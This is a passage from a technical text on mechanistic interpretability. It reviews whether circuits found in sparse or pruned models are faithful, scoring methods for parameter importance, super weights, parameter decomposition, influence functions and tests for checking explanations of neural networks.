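Gao and colleagues had already warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits failed a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes values it had on other texts instead of its average. They argued that this flaw in mean ablation probably did little harm. Fixing nodes at their averages can put a model into states it never normally enters, but they expected such states to hurt performance much more often than help it, so a circuit that still worked was probably real.

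In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) found reasons to doubt this. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple children's stories and searched for circuits in nearly the same way. The original main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, but by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

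Drori then ran the search on a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words about Leo. No sensible language model has a mechanism for this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "she" and "he", was smaller, at about 10 nodes.

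The search can succeed because it chooses which nodes to delete. Suppose three nodes affect the word "when" after a female name, with effects of +5, −3 and −2, which cancel out in the full model. If the search deletes the second and third, the remaining node strongly favours "when", although the full model does not. Gao and colleagues may be right that most deletions do harm, but a search over thousands of nodes can find the rare combinations that help.

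Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the head's value channels barely activated on anything but names. An engineer reading the pruned circuit would miss the step in which the full model finds the name.

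Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but its activation at the end of a sentence didn't distinguish them in the full model. An engineer who labelled this node "question" from the pruned model would mislabel it in the full model, which is the one people use.

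The last problem concerns new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, two rules give the same answers: use the first person's gender, or use the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule also works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it could not have relied on the second rule.

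Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit that met the target loss. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong when the genders matched. The explanation was not identifiable because both rules fit the sentences used for the search, just as the lender's records could not be used to determine which income figure a network should use. Unlike in the lender's case, the search could have used the full model to decide between the rules, but it did not.

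Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has length 10 in the full model, with a useful part of 2 pointing towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces the useful part to 0.2. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 2 and the useful part to 1, the useful part is 0.5 after rescaling. The pruned model's output then looks more certain, although the model has lost half of the useful signal. Drori tried keeping the full model's scaling factors during pruning, which made the circuits much larger. On the sentences about two people, the circuits then generalised better in a wider model but worse in a narrower one, so this fix is not enough.

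Drori's results show that the pruning method can find small, readable, accurate circuits that misrepresent the model. Drori says this has little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But it leaves the sixteenfold figure unconfirmed, because nobody has yet shown that sparse models still have smaller circuits when those circuits must also be faithful to the model.

They also don't refute the two circuits above. Drori fixed deleted nodes at zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though choosing a pronoun would then take about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has stronger evidence behind it than its size or task loss, because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail on inputs that weren't used to find it. The circuits that followed the wrong rule would have failed that kind of test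 immediately. The other 17 tasks have circuits but no such predictions, so it would be unwise to assume the same of them.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components reported similar problems and proposed a remedy. The search normally deletes everything outside the circuit at once, which can result in deletions that happen to suit the task. The commenter suggested instead deleting random subsets of the outside nodes, or subsets that an opposing optimiser selects to maximise the loss.

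With the three nodes from the nonsense example, and a circuit that keeps only the first:

| Outside nodes left running | Push towards "when" |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary pruning) | 5 |
| The second | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The third | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Both (the full model) | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 |

Ordinary pruning checks only the first row. The adversary would choose the last, and the circuit would fail. A circuit passes only if it works whichever outside nodes are running, including when all of them are, so it can't depend on switching off a node that works against it. According to the commenter, this also removes the need to hold the scaling factors fixed.

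If the adversary could choose a scheme separately for every input, it might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it pick one scheme for a whole batch of texts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses both random and adversarial ablation in this way when it breaks up a model's weights. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) fixes the same fault differently, by replacing deleted activations with ones from a misleading version of the input, such as one with the pronouns' gender reversed. It does this because setting nodes to zero or to their average can produce circuits that merely compensate for the damage.

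### Removing weights after training

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, and many engineers already delete weights from finished models to save memory. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this deletion could also produce readable circuits without sparse training, using vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with a method that deletes those with the smallest product of weight and input activation. Further training then recovered some of the lost accuracy. Models with 70% of their weights removed came within a few percentage points of the original's 83.7% accuracy, while those with 90% removed fell to about 62%. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for the nodes needed to reproduce the model's decision about whether a picture belonged to that class. The search limited the rescaling effect that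 Drori had described. Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to match their models equally well, because the outcome depends heavily on such choices.

| | Original | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights (higher means more separate groups) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

After pruning, the weights were much more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them than shuffled weights would. But the circuits grew slightly, so the decision about each class still ran through as many nodes as before, and different classes shared at least as many of them. A reviewer who looked only at a diagram of the weights would wrongly conclude that the pruned models were easier to follow.

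The circuits seem to capture weights that matter for recognising their classes. After removing 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang put back only those that had connected nodes within a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, measured as the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Accuracy for the American alligator, which had fallen from 92% to 48%, returned to 92%. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42% of the damage.

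The pruned circuits were about three and nine times smaller when measured in weights instead of nodes, but only because the whole model had lost weights. The same effect may explain some of the sixteenfold reduction in the OpenAI result, which counts edges. Twenty nodes that feed another twenty have 400 connections in a dense model but about four if one weight in 100 remains, even if the nodes compute exactly the same thing. Drori's replication suggests that this doesn't explain the whole reduction, because it counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on most comparisons.

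Zhang suggests that a network trained to be sparse can organise its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised another way. This is plausible but untested. Other researchers have trained sparse vision transformers from scratch, but Zhang did not measure the circuits in one. The two projects also differ in the kind of model, the tasks and the degree of sparsity. For now, a small number of weights is not evidence that a decision is simple, and a company that compresses a pedestrian detector shouldn't claim that this makes it more transparent.

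### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Better software could narrow this gap but probably not close it, because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits built for these blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones.

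They instead train a sparse model as a readable counterpart to a dense one. They connect the two with **bridges**, one before each attention or feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Both are matrix multiplications, except that the encoder also has a step that keeps only the largest values.

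Training adds three penalties to the sparse model's usual loss. One penalizes differences between each translation and the activations it should match. The other two use hybrid runs, in which the text passes through the early layers of one model, crosses a bridge, and continues through the later layers of the other. Both penalize differences between the hybrid's output and the dense model's own output. Covering every way of switching between the models would be ideal, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer, so Gao and colleagues use only runs with a single crossing.

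An engineer can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes and carry the change across:

change in dense model = strength × (activation wanted − activation now) × that node's row of the bridge

In one experiment, the text contained a string opening with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have had for a single mark, then carried this change over the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the other experiment, they altered a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while", which must end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", where it doesn't belong, but the effect was weaker.

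These are two hand-picked nodes in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that the dense model has and uses a direction in its activations for the type of quotation mark, but not that it finds the opening mark as the sparse model does, with one detector and one classifier. The penalties push the two models' activations to match at the bridges, but models that match there can still compute the next step differently. An engineer who wants to apply a trace from the sparse model to the dense one should therefore test the trace's predictions on the dense model, as with the long lists.

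A sparse model that makes the decisions itself is transparent by design. With a bridge, a dense model makes the decisions, so its sparse partner is a post hoc explanation, even though designers built the partner to be readable. Leo Gao seems content with that. In the post on kinds of sparsity, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. The paper proposes training bridged models only on narrow, important subjects, such as deception or refusal, where a partial account might be feasible.

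Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace a dense weight matrix W with a product of two mostly empty ones:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Engineers can rank these units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones and ablate the rest. At the same accuracy, the method needed less than 1% of the data used to train rival matrix replacements, and its circuits generally had fewer active connections. It worked on a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and, after some further training, on all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small at once.

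That model is much larger than any that has been trained with sparse weights, and Zhang's results with pruned models suggest why new units might help where deleting weights did not. Yan and colleagues rank units instead of optimising masks for the task, which probably leaves less room for the accidental circuits that Drori found. But they too judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. The factorisation is only approximate, so an engineer has to check that the replacement behaves like the original before tracing anything through it.

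## Measuring how much individual parameters matter

Yan and colleagues rank their units by an estimate of how much each one affects a task. Engineers can score single weights the same way. A weight's **parameter sensitivity** is how much the output or the loss changes when the weight changes. A company that takes "the relevance of the different parameters" in the EU AI Act to mean learned weights might report such scores. But different ways of computing them can give completely different results for the same weight.

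### Five scores for one weight

In this table, w is the weight and L is the average loss over a set of examples.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | g = ∂L/∂w | How fast does the loss change when the weight moves slightly? | One forward and one backward run per example, for all weights at once |
| Gradient times weight | g × w | Judging by the slope, how much would the loss change if the weight went to zero? | The same |
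| Fisher information | Average of (∂ ln p/∂w)², where p is the probability of an answer drawn from the model's own predictions | How much do the predictions change when the weight moves slightly, whatever the correct answers are? | Somewhat more, because software must square each example's gradient before averaging |
| Hessian-based saliency | ½ × H × w², where H = ∂²L/∂w² | Judging by the curvature, how much would the loss rise if the weight went to zero? | Several times the cost of the gradient, for an estimate of each weight's own H |
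| Ablation | (L with w set to zero) − L | How much does the loss change when the weight is gone? | One extra run per weight and example |

This example uses the valve network with the textbook's output weights, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −2. It omits the final ReLU, which doesn't change any of the network's four flags. The loss is the squared error averaged over the four possible readings. Fisher information is defined for probability distributions, so we treat the flag as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

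| Measure | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times weight | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher information | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Hessian-based saliency | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ablation | 1.5 | 1 |

The network makes no errors, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. An engineer relying on that gradient would conclude that neither weight matters, although the network fails if either is removed. Taking the gradient of the output instead of the loss avoids this problem. Hessian-based saliency matches ablation exactly here because squared error is quadratic in each of these weights. In a deep network, it only approximates the effect of ablation.

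All five scores depend on the examples used to compute them. On the old logs, h₂ is always zero, so every measure, including ablation, gives u₂ a score of zero, even though u₂ is the weight that training got wrong. A low score can therefore mean that no example in the data depended on the weight.

Ablation gives the most useful measurement, but it is slow. If a model with 8 billion weights takes 10 milliseconds per run, testing every weight on a single text would take about two and a half years. The complete Hessian, which includes how each weight affects the slope for every other weight, would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on connections in GPT-2 Small. Finding and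 scoring a circuit took 66 seconds with a gradient method and 3,322 seconds with a search that tried removing connections one at a time.

### The same function with different weights

Consider a network with two weights, y = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x), and set x to 1.

| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Gradient of the output for w₁ and w₂ | Gradient times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
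| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 and 10 | 1 and 1 |

Both versions give the same output for every x. You can always multiply the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide the weights coming out of it by the same number without changing what the network computes. By gradient, the two weights are equally important in the first version, but w₂ is 100 times as important in the second. Fisher information uses the squared gradient, so by that measure w₂ is 10,000 times as important. These scores partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale.

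This rescaling doesn't change the scores from gradient times weight, Hessian-based saliency or ablation. But the gradient-times-weight scores aren't shares of the output. The two scores add up to 2 while the output is 1, because the same signal passes through both weights in turn.

Other rearrangements affect single-weight scores too. In an attention head, rotating all the query and key vectors in the same way leaves every product q · k unchanged but changes nearly every entry in the query and key matrices. The score for one entry therefore depends on which of many equivalent pairs of matrices training happened to produce. Some models encode positions in a way that limits which rotations work.

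### Parts with a backup

Suppose y = max(u₁, u₂) and both inputs are 1. Removing either one by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. One-at-a-time ablation therefore gives each part a score of zero, and deleting every part with a zero score would destroy the output. Testing pairs would reveal the problem, but a model with 8 billion weights has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs to test.

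*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers react.

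For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though damage to one layer would be expected to disrupt the layers that depend on it as well. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that adds 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

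Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, caused this backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary for it, because their model had been trained without dropout, but they could only conjecture about the cause. They also asked whether the layer that supplies the answer in a normal run is responsible for it, or the layers that would take over if that layer were removed. In a trace of one decision, the layer that supplied the answer is responsible, because the backup layers did not produce it. But the backup layers matter just as much when the claim is that deleting a part will remove a behaviour.

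Direct effects can also mislead. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream when nothing has been removed from the model. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They confirmed by intervention that a layer adjusts this correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. An engineer who credits a layer with everything it writes may therefore count material that the next layer removes.

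### Single weights that affect everything

Some weights have enormous scores. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on test questions fell to chance.

According to Apple's summary of its researchers' work, a single weight in an early feedforward layer of Llama-7B produces one huge activation that persists through the residual stream and makes common function words less likely. Without this weight, the model strongly favours those words over ones that carry meaning. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, did little harm.

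Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. (This is a different Subramanian from the one who tested neural modules.) In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so how much a weight matters also depends on the test. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. That conclusion is premature, because in those models they removed the largest weights instead of looking for the huge activation, and Yu and colleagues had already found that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

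Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights in two models, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. When they trained 4,096 random weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from about 61% to 64%. Large weights are evidently a poor place to make changes, though most of the large weights they trained were probably not super weights as Yu and colleagues define them.

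A super weight would rank first for nearly any requirement, because removing it would stop a model from closing strings, refusing dangerous requests or answering questions about sport. Tracing any of those behaviours to that weight would be a mistake. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts that are similarly pivotal, so the same caution applies to logs of which experts ran.

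### Where a fact is and where to change it

Engineers often assume that the best place to change information in a model is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then copied the original values back into a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Layers that restored much of it carry information about the fact.

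Hase and colleagues edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one feedforward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers that tracing identified. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

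Those percentages make the result look stronger than it is, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

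Researchers often test a trace by editing the part it identifies and checking whether the behaviour changes. If edits work nearly everywhere, a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in two old models, so other kinds of behaviour could be easier to locate.

### Faithful circuits and useful ones

Seth and colleagues tested a related assumption with CircuitKIT, their software for finding circuits and using them to modify models. If a circuit faithfully accounts for a task, its scores should show which parts of the model can be deleted without harming that task. They used ten scoring methods to choose which 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to remove, then tested what remained on yes-or-no questions. The original model answered 75.5% correctly and had a perplexity of 11 on general text.

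| What the scores are based on | Accuracy kept | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times weight | 102.7% | 94 |
| A learned mask (IBCircuit) | 98.6% | 156 |
| Gradients averaged between two inputs (EAP-IG) | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random choice | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| Splitting activations into relevant and irrelevant parts (CD-T) | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Size of the weights | 50.1% | 3,335 |

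A model that keeps half its accuracy answers about 38% of questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Seth and colleagues also measured faithfulness by replacing all activations outside each circuit with those from a contrasting input and checking whether the behaviour survived. Across the ten methods, the pruned model tended to perform worse when the circuit was more faithful (a rank correlation of −0.78).

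That figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and in Seth and colleagues' wider tests the direction of the relationship changed from task to task. It shows that a faithfulness score can't replace testing the change itself, but not that faithfulness is harmful. The score may not be enough because the faithfulness test leaves the rest of the model running on realistic activations, whereas pruning removes it.

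Results differed for other uses. When Seth and colleagues stored less important parts at lower precision, this kind of faithfulness didn't predict the outcome, but a version measured by setting the parts outside the circuit to zero did (0.73). When they retrained only 30% of the weights, choosing them by circuit worked no better on average than choosing them at random.

Two faithful circuits can also have little in common. On a much-studied task in GPT-2 Small, CD-T's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, but its 15 most important components included none of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms? (2026)* reports that the more faithful of two circuits sometimes does worse on new examples. In one setting, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points when this happened.

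### From "this weight matters" to "this weight serves that purpose"

The valve network is small enough for us to see what would justify the stronger claim. Suppose an engineer says u₂ is there to cancel the flag when both sensors are open.

Removing a parameter should have a specific effect. Setting u₂ to zero changes the flag for [1, 1] from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three cases unchanged. A super weight would fail this test because removing it affects the output too broadly. In a larger network, a comparison with random weights would show how unusual a specific effect is.

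The claim should also predict the size and direction of the effect. When u₂ is −1, the flag for two open sensors should be 1, which matches the result. In a network with backups, the engineer would have to remove the suspected backups at the same time, or a weight that performs the function could appear to have no effect.

Passing these tests shows what the weight does, but a weight can reliably do something nobody wanted. To connect the weight with a purpose, the engineer needs to show that it has its value because of something the designers did to meet a requirement. Here, training lowered u₂ towards −2 only after the engineers added the case of two open sensors to meet the requirement "flag disagreement", so the weight's role can be traced to that requirement.

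In a large network, a single weight rarely has a distinct function to test, and few companies can afford to measure the effect of each group of training examples by retraining the model without it. Researchers have tried to find better units to test than single weights and cheaper ways to estimate the effects of training examples.

### Splitting the weights into better units

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, argues that networks don't divide naturally into their architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Parameter decomposition aims to split the weights themselves into units, without assuming that these match neurons or heads.

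Suppose a matrix doubles each of two numbers, so its only nonzero weights are 2 and 2, and suppose its input is always either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both weights are in use every time. But the matrix is also the sum of two simple pieces, one that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference:

[2 0; 0 2] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

| Input | First piece gives | Second piece gives | Total |
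|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

Each piece matters for one of the two kinds of input and can be deleted for the other. The pieces are rank-one matrices, which means that each responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction.

The first method in this family, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input. Every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for big models. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one components and checks them by removing random combinations. Researchers had applied it to one layer of GPT-2 Small, but not to a complete language model.

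*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the latest version, called VPD. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for each token. A helper network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. The software may weaken a piece to any level between its importance and full strength, and the output should hardly change. It picks these levels partly at random and partly with an adversary, so VPD can't rate two pieces as unimportant merely because they cancel each other out.

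The Goodfire researchers split 24 matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed an average of 205 per token. The pieces in attention layers usually spanned several heads. Two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

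| What they left running | Loss | Share of its training after which the original model did equally well |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last row matters for a trace because an engineer would want to explain a decision using only the important pieces. Those pieces alone reproduce a much weaker model than the original. The decomposition also fails under an adversarial search for harmful combinations. The difference between its predictions and the original's, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, but they acknowledge that the pieces are not at all robust at 160 steps. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

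Yan and colleagues tried VPD on single matrices while testing their own rival method. The original form of VPD didn't match the models closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to change its training objective. Parameter decomposition is promising because it deals directly with arbitrary scaling and with parts that cancel out, but it is not yet a sound basis for a compliance claim.

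### Which training examples shaped a weight

**Influence functions** address the other half of the problem. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers retrained it without a particular example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* explains that they replace the true effect of giving an example more weight with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. For an example z among n training examples, removing it changes the weights by about

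change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on z

where H is the complete Hessian of the training loss. Multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of the output for that weight, and adding up the results, gives the estimated change in the output. An engineer can also add up the results for one part of the network only, to estimate which examples affected the output through that part.

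Suppose a model has one weight and predicts the average of its training data, which is 1, 2 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, training sets the weight to 3. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so removing that example should change the weight by about −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 would give 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, and for this model the estimate improves as the dataset grows.

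Nobody can store or invert the complete Hessian of a large network, so researchers use approximations. Retraining provides the exact answer, and one common check is whether the estimates predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting (2026)* notes that several recent studies of large language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the actual effects of reweighting or removing training examples.

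An example can also score highly because it shares with the question some other feature that merely tends to occur alongside the behaviour under study, as *Under the Influence (2026)* warns. If an engineer asks which pictures taught a detector to recognise pedestrians, pictures of zebra crossings might rank highly because the test picture contains one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods (2026)* adds that any single method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company should therefore name its attribution method in advance and report all its results.

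Even so, influence functions estimate how training examples affect a model, whereas Steerling-8B's search only finds similar passages. They also estimate the link between weights and examples that Aravantinos and Diehl gave up on. Gradient routing makes that link more certain, but only if designers choose it before training. For a finished pedestrian detector, an engineer could use influence scores to find the pictures that seem to have shaped its "legs" unit, then retrain a small version without them and check whether the unit still responds to legs.

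## Testing whether a trace is true

Retraining a detector without certain pictures tests the link between a unit and its training data. It doesn't show what the unit does, or whether the method used to find the unit would give equally convincing results on a network that had learned nothing. The tests below address these two questions, and each can catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
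|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the effect of a change, then make the change | The part affects the output as the explanation says | Whether this happens in ordinary use |
| 2. Compare the altered activations with ordinary ones | The effect doesn't come from a state the network never enters | Whether the method would find such a part anywhere |
| 3. Run the method on a random network or a meaningless task | The finding depends on what the network learned | Whether the label is right |
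| 4. Repeat with other seeds and settings | The finding doesn't hinge on an arbitrary choice | Whether every repeat makes the same mistake |
| 5. Test a rival explanation | The explanation fits better than that rival | Rivals that nobody thought of |
| 6. Predict behaviour on new inputs | The explanation holds beyond the examples behind it | Inputs unlike any of those tested |

### Predicting what a change will do

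Writing the prediction first stops an engineer from adjusting the explanation to fit the result. In one precise version of the test, called an **interchange intervention**, the engineer runs the network on one input but replaces the activation of one part with the activation it had on a different input. If the explanation is a small algorithm, the engineer makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the algorithm's output matches the network's.

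One explanation of the textbook valve network is "raise the flag if at least one sensor is open, unless both are". Under this explanation, a positive h₁ would mean "at least one is open" and a positive h₂ would mean "both are open". To test it, the engineer runs the network on [0, 1] but sets h₂ to 1, its value on [1, 1]. Under the explanation, both statements are now true, so the flag should not be raised. The network computes ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, as predicted.

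Testing only the named parts isn't enough. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers until every swap of activations in the named parts had the effect that a chosen algorithm predicted, but units outside those parts still affected the output. An engineer therefore also needs to check that swaps elsewhere change nothing.

As with u₂ in the valve network, the prediction must include the size of the effect as well as its direction. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to write steps of proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Some tasks needed one rule, such as proving "p and q", and others combined rules, as in "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined tasks contained units that were in none of the matching single-rule circuits. If those units combine rules, removing them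 should reduce accuracy on the combined tasks but not on the single-rule tasks. In a sparse model, removing them reduced accuracy on the five combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or more.

Accuracy fell on every task, as predicted, but a model that still gets 94% hardly depends on the missing units. An engineer who had predicted only that accuracy would fall would have counted this result as a success. Sheng and Fu also removed smaller, matched sets of units from inside and outside the group. Whether removing the inside or the outside set did more selective damage depended on the task.

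### Keeping the change realistic

A swap can put a network into a state that no input produces. On ordinary runs of the valve network, h₁ and h₂ are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). Any swap that changes only h₂ creates a pair that is none of these. For example, (2, 0) gives an output of 2, although the network's output never exceeds 1 on ordinary runs. Each value is normal by itself, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would miss the problem.

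Every version of the test on h₂ has this problem, because h₁ fully determines h₂. The result still shows how h₂ affects the flag, which is what the claim "h₂ cancels the flag" is about. In a large network, a unit has many more routes to the output, so an abnormal state could cause effects that never occur in use.

The replacement value can change the result of a test. When Gupta and colleagues set parts of their models to average activations, only parts inside the known circuits affected the output. When they used zeros, parts outside the circuits also affected it. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that the result fits the common view that zeros are unreliable.

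With pictures, an engineer can change the input instead. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) takes replacement activations from photographs in which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. The edited pictures still look like photographs, but mixing activations from two realistic pictures can produce an unrealistic combination, so the engineer still needs the comparison with ordinary runs.

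### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. A saliency map that explains the classifier's decision should change as its trained weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout.

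Integrated gradients, which Madsen and colleagues use for the early part of Steerling-8B, gave a mixed result. When the maps kept their signs, their correlation with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But people could still make out the pictured bird in the maps. Methods of this kind multiply each pixel by something like its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so only the digit can show up, whatever the network has learned.

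In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of them. These networks had only memorised their examples and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

A method can also fail a test because the test is flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the correct map and a meaningless one may both highlight that object. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, the maps highlighted that object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A control is therefore informative only if a correct explanation and a meaningless one would look different.

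Newer methods need the same control. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

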